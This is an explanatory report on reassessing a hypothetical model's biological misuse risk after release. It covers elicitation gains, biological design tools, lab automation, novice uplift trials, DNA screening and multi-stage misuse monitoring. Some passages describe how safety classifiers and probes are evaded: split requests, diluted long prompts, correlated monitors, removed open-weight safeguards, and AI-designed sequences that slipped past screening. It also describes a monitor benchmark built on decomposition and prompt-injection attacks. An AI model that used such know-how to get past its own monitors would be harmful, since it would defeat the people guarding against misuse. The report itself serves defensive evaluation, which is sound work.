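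These results may apply less to biological misuse. The models were told which answers were correct, and someone attacking a computer system usually learns just as directly whether an attempt worked. Someone planning laboratory work may have to wait for an experiment, so a model that improves through repeated attempts may gain less. The studies also suggest that Model M could become more dangerous without any new technique. If token prices fall, most novices may be able to afford a budget that few could afford when the model was released a year earlier.

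Scaffolding makes a similar difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published his predictions and then ran five models with three kinds of scaffolding on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Changing the scaffolding shifted one model's accuracy on the harder questions by up to 28 points. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffolding also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

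Starace expected stronger models to depend less on scaffolding, but they did not reliably do so. On the harder questions, with faulty attempts removed, the most capable Claude model in the study gained more from structured scaffolding than the smaller Claude models did. Evaluators therefore cannot assume the elicitation gap will close on its own as models improve. Starace also cites an earlier result from Pimpale and colleagues, in which one model solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

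### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest recent example involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. Software called a harness connects the model to the game and controls what the model can remember between moves.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages (compaction). Without any change to the model,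 the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then made a similar comparison itself. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that are not public. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface and lets them carry forward notes they choose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

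| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, for $37,317 | 98.4%, for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6%, for $48,090 | 98.4%, for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 81 points at low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run, so a difference as small as 98.4% versus 99.9% means little. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 36 points at all six levels.

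The way testers connect a model to a task can matter more than how much they let it reason. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Better elicitation may also cost a user nothing extra, since every run with the Provider Adapter was cheaper than its Standard counterpart. A regulator who saw only the 62.7% result would have badly underestimated what an ordinary customer could get by switching on features that OpenAI already offered.

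ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so the gap does not show that Astra improved after release. The gap is also not a compute-equivalent gain, which would require scores from models trained with different amounts of compute. Because 99.9% is so close to the maximum score, the test could not have registered a larger improvement. Results on puzzle games with fixed rules are also weak evidence about biology or hacking, where forgetting earlier reasoning may be a smaller or larger obstacle. ARC Prize does not claim that the result amounts to general intelligence.

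Comparing scores from different harnesses gives a false picture of progress between models. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the news site The Next Web, reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. A developer needs a fixed set-up to compare models, but needs the best set-up a user could obtain to judge whether a model is dangerous.

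### Which models and which enhancements

Few developers could repeat every test on every old model, so they should give priority to models like M, whose release was justified by their limited capabilities. Among those, the developer should start with the most capable, since Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements. It should also check at least one smaller model, because the smallest Claude model in Starace's study was more sensitive to scaffolding than the middle one. The developer can leave out a model it has withdrawn from sale only if the weights have stayed private.

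The list of enhancements should cover all five kinds, along with the settings in the developer's own products and the scaffolding that customers actually use. Testers can start by trying each one separately on the automated test and then combine the best few. Ten enhancements have 1,023 possible combinations, but trying all ten separately and then every combination of the best three takes only 14 runs. This shortcut could miss two techniques that help only when used together, so testers should add any other combination that might plausibly work. If customers can fine-tune the model, the tests should include fine-tuning. Testers should also use a version that does not refuse, or they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

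### How large a budget

The developer should base the budget for each attempt on the threat model. Suppose Model M's tokens cost $4 per million and the person of concern could spend $400 on an attempt. The test should then allow 100 million tokens per attempt. With 200 questions and five attempts at each, that could cost $400,000. To reduce the cost, the developer might use the full budget on 40 randomly chosen questions and a tenth of it on the other 160, for at most $112,000.

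A long attempt also gives the results for every smaller budget, if the testers record how many tokens the model had used when it first reached the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of results against budget instead of a single score. The low end shows what a casual user could do, and the high end shows what a well-funded one could do. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has found only a lower bound on the model's capability.

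### Telling a real gain from noise or contamination

Before trying a new technique, the testers should repeat the original test with the original set-up. If Model M no longer scores about 40%, something in the product has changed, and they need to find out what changed before attributing any difference to the new technique.

Suppose a model solves 40% of the test questions with the old set-up and 48% with new scaffolding. If the testers drew a different 200 questions each time, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be almost 10 points, so the 8-point gain could be chance. They can compare the two set-ups much more precisely by using the same 200 questions for both. The model might then solve 24 questions with the new scaffolding that it failed with the old set-up, and fail 8 that it had solved. If the two set-ups were equally good, those 32 questions should split about evenly, and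 a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

Repeated attempts at a question provide less information than new questions, because a model that fails a hard question once will probably fail it again. Five attempts at each of 200 questions provide as much information as somewhere between 200 and 1,000 independent results. Starace accounted for this by grouping attempts by question when he calculated his margins of error.

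Trying more techniques also raises the chance that a useless one will look useful. If ten useless techniques each have a 5% chance of looking useful, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Luck is also likely to inflate the best set-up's score somewhat. The testers should therefore run that set-up again on questions they did not use to choose it.

Contamination means that test answers have reached the model, so a higher score reflects copying or memory. Re-testing an old model reduces this risk because, if its weights have not changed, it cannot have learned from material published since it was trained. Answers can still reach it through a web search, new fine-tuning data or scaffolding that someone adjusted to suit the questions. ARC Prize keeps its main test tasks off the public internet, requires companies not to retain them, and doesn't enable web search, which could leak them.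 It also monitors the difference between scores on public and non-public tasks, since a change may mean that the non-public tasks have leaked.

A developer testing for misuse cannot simply switch off web search, because real users have it, but it can write new questions of similar difficulty and read the transcripts for signs that the model found an answer key. If a technique adds 12 points on the old questions and only 1 on the new ones, the gain is probably not real. Gains from scaffolding can also fail to carry over to new tasks, even when no answers have leaked. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

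Suppose Model M scores 53% with new scaffolding at the larger budget and 51% on fresh questions. The drop is small enough to be chance, and both scores are above the 50% trigger, so the register requires an immediate biology classifier and a new trial. The Model M group should get the scaffolding in a form that a novice could realistically obtain and use. If only an expert can set it up, the trial may find little uplift, and the developer should repeat the trial when someone publishes an easier version.

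## Tracking biological design tools and laboratory automation

Model M can become more dangerous even if nobody finds a better way to run it, because other people release specialised tools that it can help a novice to use. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models, which learn from text, mainly bring existing knowledge within reach of more people. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and mainly extend what skilled people can do, which raises the worst harm that anyone could cause. If a language model helps novices use a design tool, both effects occur together. Sandbrink wrote that these risks were still largely speculative, and he wanted researchers to follow how the two kinds of system interact.

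A novice who wants to design a protein has to choose a suitable tool, install it, prepare data in the right format and judge which of its suggestions are worth making in a laboratory. Each step normally takes training. A general model can explain the steps, and a model set up as an agent may carry out some of them itself and then write the instructions for a laboratory robot. None of this requires a change to the model, so a developer that re-tests Model M only with the tools available at its release will miss what it can do with newer ones.

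The success rates from the earlier example, in which a research group released a free design tool, show how much the combination matters:

| | Internet only | Internet and Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool's release | 10% | 12% |
| After the tool's release | 11% | 24% |

The tool alone adds one percentage point to the success rate, and Model M alone adds two. If the effects added up, 13% of the people with both would succeed, but 24% do. The other 11 points come from the combination, so an evaluator who tested the tool and Model M separately would have found little wrong with either. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the new uplift of 13 points runs from about 6 to 20. The developer can no longer rule out that the uplift exceeds its limit of 10 points, although it cannot be sure that it does.

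General-purpose models are also starting to do the work of specialized biological design tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude designed protein binders for 14 targets. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen molecule, and designing them is an important step in developing a drug. Anthropic does not offer such abilities to general users of its most capable model. A list of design tools should therefore include general-purpose models with these abilities.

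### Counting the tools and rating their danger

In 2025, the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. It counted 1,107 tools from 76 countries, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), though a RAND Europe presentation from January 2026 gives 1,131. Almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. If most of the tools date from those six years, about 500 came out in the last two, or roughly 20 a month.

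*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how a team rated AI biological tools for misuse risk. The team sorted the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering, genome design and the automation of experiments, and chose 57 state-of-the-art tools for closer study. For each one, it assessed which abilities a malicious user could exploit, which steps toward harm those abilities would help with, how mature the tool was and how easily people could get it. It then combined these ratings into a single score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the tools as Red, meaning high concern, and 15 as Amber, meaning they should be assessed case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

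Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and 47 of the 57 (82.5%) had at least one open component. The first figure partly reflects the scoring method, which takes availability into account and so makes open tools more likely to rate Red. More tellingly, the index found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers of the riskier tools were apparently no more careful about releasing them. Exceptions include Google DeepMind, which restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers. But Bengio and colleagues cite a separate survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

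Design tools are harder to track than frontier language models, which only a few companies can afford to train. Zakaria points out that many teams can build a design tool with modest computing power and public data. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, expects these tools to need their own policy. A tool's rating can also go out of date when other people modify the tool after its release. Chan and colleagues describe a genome model whose developers excluded data on viruses that infect people from its training. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training.

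Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the team assessed them, so a similar list made today would probably look quite different. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. It is building an observatory that will search the web for new tools, use a language model to sort them and send the most worrying to experts. It will publish summaries and give trusted government users the detail. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, already publishes a repeated survey, the *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. Its Spring 2026 edition found steady, incremental progress since the previous edition in March, which is the kind of progress that event triggers alone would easily miss.

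### A procedure for watching new tools

Roehner, Bartley and colleagues (2026), in *Building Barricades*, propose a procedure that a developer could adapt. They work at RTX BBN Technologies, a defence research company, and borrow much of the approach from cybersecurity. It has three stages:

1. **Scan continuously.** Software follows new publications, social media, news and changes to websites, and people check what it finds.
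2. **Keep only the tools that are both distinct and accessible.** A tool that duplicates an existing one adds little, and a tool that nobody outside one laboratory can get is not yet a widespread threat.
3. **Assess the rest through increasingly strict gates.** The assessors ask how likely a malicious person would be to install the tool, run it and get a potentially harmful result.

Roehner and colleagues want a separate set of gates for each type of tool. They would keep the details and thresholds secret so that nobody can design a tool or project to stay below them, but outsiders then could not check whether the gates are strict enough. A developer could reduce this problem by showing the gates to a regulator in confidence.

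The second stage makes the work manageable for one person. At 20 new tools a month, Model M's biosecurity specialist would find about 60 at each quarterly update. Suppose a first look takes 15 minutes and a full assessment takes two days. Assessing all 60 in full would take 120 working days, which is more than one person has in a quarter. If only eight are distinct and accessible, first looks at all 60 take 15 hours and full assessments of the eight take 16 days.

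The workload also depends on which tools the scan covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, focuses its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experiment planning, especially when agents use them. The brief mostly leaves out tools that classify, interpret or check data for harmless purposes.

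Whether a tool is accessible depends on what help the user has. A novice may be able to use a program that only a specialist can install if Model M writes the commands. The specialist should therefore judge accessibility with Model M available, and should keep a list of the tools that were distinct but too awkward to use. Roehner and colleagues note that once one group has overcome such an obstacle, it may disappear for everyone, since the group can publish its solution. A new interface for a two-year-old tool can matter more than a new tool, but a scan for new names alone would miss it.

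### Laboratory automation since 2023

A design has no effect until someone makes it, and in 2023 Boiko and colleagues published early evidence that a language model could direct that work too. Their system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to design, carry out and improve chemical reactions on automated equipment. People still moved the sample plates between machines by hand but did not make the decisions. Another system from that period, ChemCrow, combined GPT-4 with specialist chemistry software and a robotic platform.

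Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a group of cooperating AI agents that planned gene-editing experiments, which junior researchers then carried out successfully. On ABC-Bench, a set of tests for AI agents, every agent tested did better than the median expert at laboratory-automation tasks. The benchmark study also included three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot followed scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. BioMARS, a system with a two-armed robot, writes a protocol, turns it into instructions for the robot and watches for mistakes. It can grow cells and transfer them to fresh containers about as well as a person.

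A user may not need to own a robot, because cloud laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 small reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to run. Over six rounds, the model used the results to plan the next experiments, and it cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%. Staff still handled the reagents and improved the protocols.

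People therefore still chose the goal, obtained the materials, prepared the equipment and dealt with whatever the software in these projects could not. An October update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called people essential for oversight and implementation. All of the demonstrations came from skilled teams that had chosen a suitable task and set up the laboratory for it. They are good evidence that a model can operate equipment, but weak evidence that a novice with the same model could get a difficult project to work.

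Model M's specialist can keep a short record for each new system of the steps that people still perform, and update it when one disappears. Steps where a person can refuse, such as supplying materials or accepting customers, matter more than steps that only require skill, such as pipetting. If a robot takes over the pipetting, a novice no longer has to learn it, but nobody was using that step to stop misuse. A cloud laboratory that began to accept orders from strangers without review would remove a defence as well as a practical difficulty.

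### A randomised trial of novices, and its date

Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices either to use language models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet alone while attempting tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks stood in for parts of a workflow used in virus research. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

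Those percentages correspond to four people with language models and five without. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit on the whole workflow, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Even if ten people with language models had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

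Participants with language models did make somewhat more progress on the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a reduction of about a quarter and more than a doubling. The researchers also decided on this analysis after the trial. The estimate justifies a larger trial but doesn't establish that the models helped.

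The result is specific to mid-2025 because both groups' chances depended on what was available then. Newer models may give better advice, people may have learned to ask better questions, and an agent may now operate software that participants had to work out alone. A developer should record the finding as "no significant gain for novices with mid-2025 models" and list the tools participants could use. If the developer records only that AI does not help novices in the laboratory, someone will eventually apply that finding to untested models and tools. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

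Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. This result differs from that of the study described above, but the two are compatible because that study tested physical work and this one tested analysis on a computer. Model M's own trial used planning tasks, so it resembles the computer-based study more than the physical one.

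### Are physical skill and materials still the bottleneck?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make a careful case for scepticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. One had no internet-only comparison group. The RAND and OpenAI studies each had one and found no statistically significant benefit. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but didn't publish enough detail to judge it. Even if a model helped greatly with planning, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

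Peppin and colleagues were equally doubtful about design tools. Models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, often performed worse in drug research than their reputation suggested. Biological data is expensive to produce and much of it is private, so they expected progress to be slow and uneven. They found no case in which anyone had used a biological AI tool to cause harm, and no published experiments on the danger that AI might misdirect autonomous laboratories. They regarded the risk as a future one, and recommended that researchers study the whole route to harm and keep reassessing new models.

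Some of this evidence is now dated. Researchers have since used AI to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. The robot experiments also supply some of the evidence on laboratory automation that was missing in 2024. Other parts of the case still hold. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental confirmation, and they judge that practical knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biology, likewise says that getting information from a model is only one small step in a long process.

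Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that the barrier was never as high as the sceptics believe. The disagreement is largely over tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people rarely write down. Sandbrink distinguishes different forms of it. One is the muscle memory of handling a pipette, which a chatbot's advice can hardly replace but a robot might. Another is the small adjustments to a procedure that experienced people know and could explain if asked, which a language model may well be able to supply. A third is spread across a team whose members have different specialities, and a model that knows something of every field could partly stand in for such a team.

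Scores on written tests support the claim that models have much of the knowledge that people can put into words. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialised questions about experiments that have gone wrong, the best model in the original study answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. But Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason not to infer too much from such scores, since a person has to recognise the problem, describe it properly and carry out the advice. Harvard's Belfer Center takes a position between the two camps, writing that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that experts struggle even to identify the barriers, let alone tell whether AI is lowering them.

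A calculation with Model M's figures shows why the bottleneck matters even to someone who expects it to disappear. Suppose that only one in twenty of the novices who plan the harmless project successfully could then do the laboratory work. With the new design tool available, the shares that finish the whole project are:

- with Model M: 24% × 5% = 1.2%
- without Model M: 11% × 5% ≈ 0.6%

Uplift on the whole project is then less than one percentage point, and the sceptics are right that poor laboratory skills keep almost everyone from finishing. If a cheap robot gave everyone a 50% chance of completing the laboratory work, the share who finish would rise to 12% with Model M and 5.5% with only the internet, and uplift would rise to 6.5 points. If people needed Model M to program the robot, the internet-only share would stay at about 0.6% and uplift would exceed 11 points. Better planning may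 therefore add little danger while the laboratory work is hard, and much more once it becomes easy.

A developer may reasonably rely on the physical bottleneck, but it should record it in its register as an assumption, with evidence and a person assigned to monitor it. Model M's developer never did this because it thought the planning trial was enough. If it now wants to argue that Model M is safe despite a 13-point uplift in planning, it also needs a trial of laboratory work.

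### When DNA screening failed and was repaired

Defences outside an AI system can get stronger or weaker. DNA suppliers screen orders with software that compares each one with known dangerous sequences. In 2023, Sandbrink warned that design tools would weaken this defence by producing harmful proteins that did not resemble the known ones. He recommended that screening software also predict what a protein would look like.

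Wittmann and colleagues tested this defence in a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in 2025. They used AI design tools to generate altered versions of proteins of concern, entirely on a computer, and submitted the sequences to the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The software could not detect them reliably, so the researchers worked with its makers on a patch before publishing. The patched tools detected an average of about 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to keep their original function.

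The 97% figure covers only those sequences, and nobody made the proteins to test which would have worked. The patch also helps only where suppliers use it. The Belfer Center lists unscreened vendors and orders split across several companies among the remaining weaknesses. Still, the case is encouraging because researchers found the problem and reduced it before anyone is known to have exploited it.

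This case also shows a gap in Model M's register. The developer's specialist watches for a large supplier that stops screening, but here the suppliers kept screening with software that was no longer adequate. A better measure is the share of a confidential set of test orders that the software detects. The developer could ask the software's makers to report this share after each major new design tool is released, so it would not need to hold the dangerous test set itself.

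More improvements may follow. Roehner and colleagues report that an industry group has begun to extend screening to genes that could help someone produce certain toxins. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* that design tools keep tamper-evident records, so that a supplier could check how a customer arrived at a sequence. They consider the technology mature. The harder problems are that no organisation exists to run the system, some researchers would bear more of the burden than others, and few institutions have staff to review the records. RAND (2026) recommends nine layers of defence, including wider screening of products and customers, but cautions that some will take years to build. Model M's developer should count a defence only once it is working.

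Better screening would lower the risk without changing the result of Model M's trial, because the participants worked on a harmless project that a screening company would have no reason to stop. If uplift rises while screening improves, the developer has to report both, since combining them into one judgement would hide how much the release now depends on other companies.

### What would reopen the finding on Model M

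A full trial needs 400 people, so it makes sense to follow most events with a cheaper check:

| Event | First check | Result that reopens the finding |
|---|---|---|
| A design tool appears that is distinct and accessible with Model M's help | 30 people with no training in biology attempt the trial's planning task with the tool and Model M | Six or more succeed |
| Someone publishes an agent that connects general models to existing design tools | The automated test, with the agent attached | A score of 50% or more |
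| A robot or cloud laboratory begins to accept instructions that a novice could give through Model M | Model M directs a harmless procedure | The procedure usually works without an expert's corrections |
| Outsiders publish a new trial of novices | A comparison of its models, tools and participants with Model M's | A relevant result that cannot rule out an uplift of 10 points |
| Screening software misses more of the test orders | A request to its makers for the cause and a date for the repair | No repair within a month; the developer then reassesses the whole risk |

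The check with 30 people is deliberately rough. If the true success rate is still 12%, there is about a one in seven chance that six or more people will succeed and the developer will run an unnecessary trial. If the rate has risen to 24%, the check will detect the increase about three times in four. The developer may still find a missed increase in the annual trial.

Reopening the finding means only that the old trial no longer supports Model M's release, not that the model is dangerous. The developer should run the biology classifier until a new trial is complete, as it would after a high score on the automated test. If automation caused the alarm, both groups in the new trial should have the robot and any new design tool, and should use the robot to complete a harmless laboratory task.

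The developer should also include a third group, for comparison, that uses the best open-weight model. RAND tested several open-weight models and found that they were about as capable as frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. If the third group does as well as the Model M group, restricting Model M will achieve little by itself, and the developer's most useful step may be to warn the DNA suppliers and the government.

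A design tool may also be too difficult for novices even with Model M's help. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Before the specialist marks such a tool as harmless, the developer should repeat the check with 30 biology students and compare them with a similar group who have the tool but not Model M.

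## Detecting misuse in everyday use of the model

Model M's developer can use repeated tests and lists of new tools to learn what the model could help people do. To learn whether anyone is trying to misuse it, the developer also has to examine everyday use. Suppose Model M handles 10 million conversations a day, and one in a million is part of an attempt to cause serious harm. The developer has to find those ten conversations each day, preferably while they are still going on, without reading all 10 million.

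### From a single message to a decision about an account

The early stages of a monitoring pipeline use few resources and examine everything, while the later stages use more and examine only what looks suspicious.

The pipeline usually starts with classifiers that scan requests and answers. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's text and another for the model's. Some attackers got past it with requests and answers that each looked harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This classifier runs while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway.

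A probe is a very small classifier that reads the numbers a model already computes internally as it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A developer can therefore run a probe on all its traffic.

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. This combination cost about a fiftieth as much as the language model alone and made fewer errors, though the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, partly because averaging over a long document dilutes a brief harmful passage. A new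 design that uses the highest-scoring points in the text reduced this problem.

Some misuse is visible only across an account's activity over time. A user who asks a model to click a button on a website might be testing the site or defrauding advertisers, and no one can tell which from a single request. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic looked for such misuse in 2025. A language model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens, then summarises hundreds of these summaries together, usually for one user. In the second summary, the model grades any possible harm and cites the interactions behind it. When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to use. Summaries of a whole account are harder to check because they contain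 more inference.

Clustering looks for patterns across accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A model writes a short description of each conversation, and software groups similar descriptions. A second model then names and summarises each group. On almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at that price a day of Model M's traffic would cost about $4,900.

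Finally, people review what the automated tools find and decide what to do. In the process Sumers and colleagues describe, a reviewer reads the account summary first and, if it suggests a violation, reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The company can then warn the user or close the account. The more an action would harm an innocent user, the more certain the developer should be before taking it. A classifier can reasonably refuse an answer by itself, since a mistake would only annoy the user. But a person should approve any ban, because wrongly closing an account could stop a business from working. Anthropic doesn't act automatically on Clio's clusters alone, because a suspicious cluster may include innocent users.

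### Known misuse and unfamiliar misuse

A classifier mostly finds the kinds of misuse its makers trained it to find. Summaries and clusters of conversations can also reveal kinds that nobody listed. Anthropic's summarising monitor flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, although its instructions did not mention them. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use conversations because it doubted it had foreseen every risk.

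Clustering can also expose a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. Clusters with high ratings but few flags suggested missed violations, such as translations of sexually explicit text, which the classifiers often missed. The comparison also revealed false alarms, where the classifiers had flagged many conversations that the model rated as harmless, including advice on job applications and the combat statistics of monsters in *Dungeons & Dragons*. The developer can use such findings to retrain the classifier, including on kinds of misuse that were previously unfamiliar.

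Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is not useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. One person working alone on a dangerous project would not form a cluster, and a classifier would catch that person only if the project resembled something in its training. Misuse that is both rare and new is the hardest to find, and for biological risks it may also be the most serious.

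### Nine true cases among ten thousand false ones

Suppose Model M's first classifier detects 90% of harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag:

- harmful conversations: 10 × 90% = 9
- harmless conversations: 9,999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000

When harmful conversations are very rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than true ones. This is called the base-rate problem. In a hypothetical deployment, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real, and the developer would need more than 300 full-time reviewers if each alarm took 15 minutes to review. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms a day, while perfect detection would add only one true case.

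A second stage helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first stage's. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, it would pass on about 8 of the 9 true cases and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Four reviewers could handle that many alarms, and about one in 13 would be real. However, the pipeline would miss about two harmful conversations a day instead of one.

In practice the stages are rarely independent, because they tend to make errors on the same conversations. A developer might measure the second stage's 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, such as ones about recipes or homework, but the second stage only processes conversations the first has flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the first stage's 10,000 false alarms come from biologists and security specialists doing their jobs, and the second stage flags half of those and 1% of the rest. It would then pass on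 590 false alarms instead of 100, and only about one alarm in 74 would be real. The developer should therefore measure the second stage's false-alarm rate on the first stage's false alarms.

Dependence between the stages also has a smaller effect in the other direction. Well-disguised requests that get past the first stage never reach the second, and the blatant ones that the first stage catches will probably be caught by the second too. The second stage may therefore lose fewer true cases than the calculation assumes.

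Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that monitors of the same kind are less independent of each other when they compared monitors on thousands of exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards. Two classifiers built from language models ranked the exchanges more similarly than a probe and a classifier did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A second monitor therefore adds more if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they begin with a summary of the alleged harm. Reading a random sample of the account's other interactions can help them see an innocent explanation.

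### Figures from deployed classifiers

Anthropic's researchers set the sensitivity of their first classifiers by capping false alarms on several sets of harmless requests, then choosing the settings that caught the most known attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chatbot. The estimate is rough because the increase amounts to only about 19 conversations. The system also required 23% more computation.

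Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The paper compares the last design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. In this fairer comparison, refusals fell modestly and cost fell greatly.

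The figures for the last design come from a trial on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the same shares applied to Model M's conversations, the second stage would examine 550,000 a day and the system would flag 5,000. Even if those 5,000 included all ten harmful conversations, only one flag in 500 would be correct. That accuracy may be acceptable when a flag only blocks an answer, but it would be far too low for closing accounts.

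The trial could not measure what share of real misuse the system caught, because nobody knew how much there was. Model M's developer could not find out by reading unflagged conversations. If the first classifier misses one harmful conversation a day, a reviewer would have to read about 10 million unflagged ones, on average, to find it. Developers therefore estimate the detection rate from known or staged attacks, which may differ from real misuse.

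### A benchmark for misuse monitors

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests whether monitors recognise misuse of AI agents and whether they do so at the right moment. The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts for comparison and "refusal twins", which copy a harmful transcript up to a certain point and then have the agent refuse.

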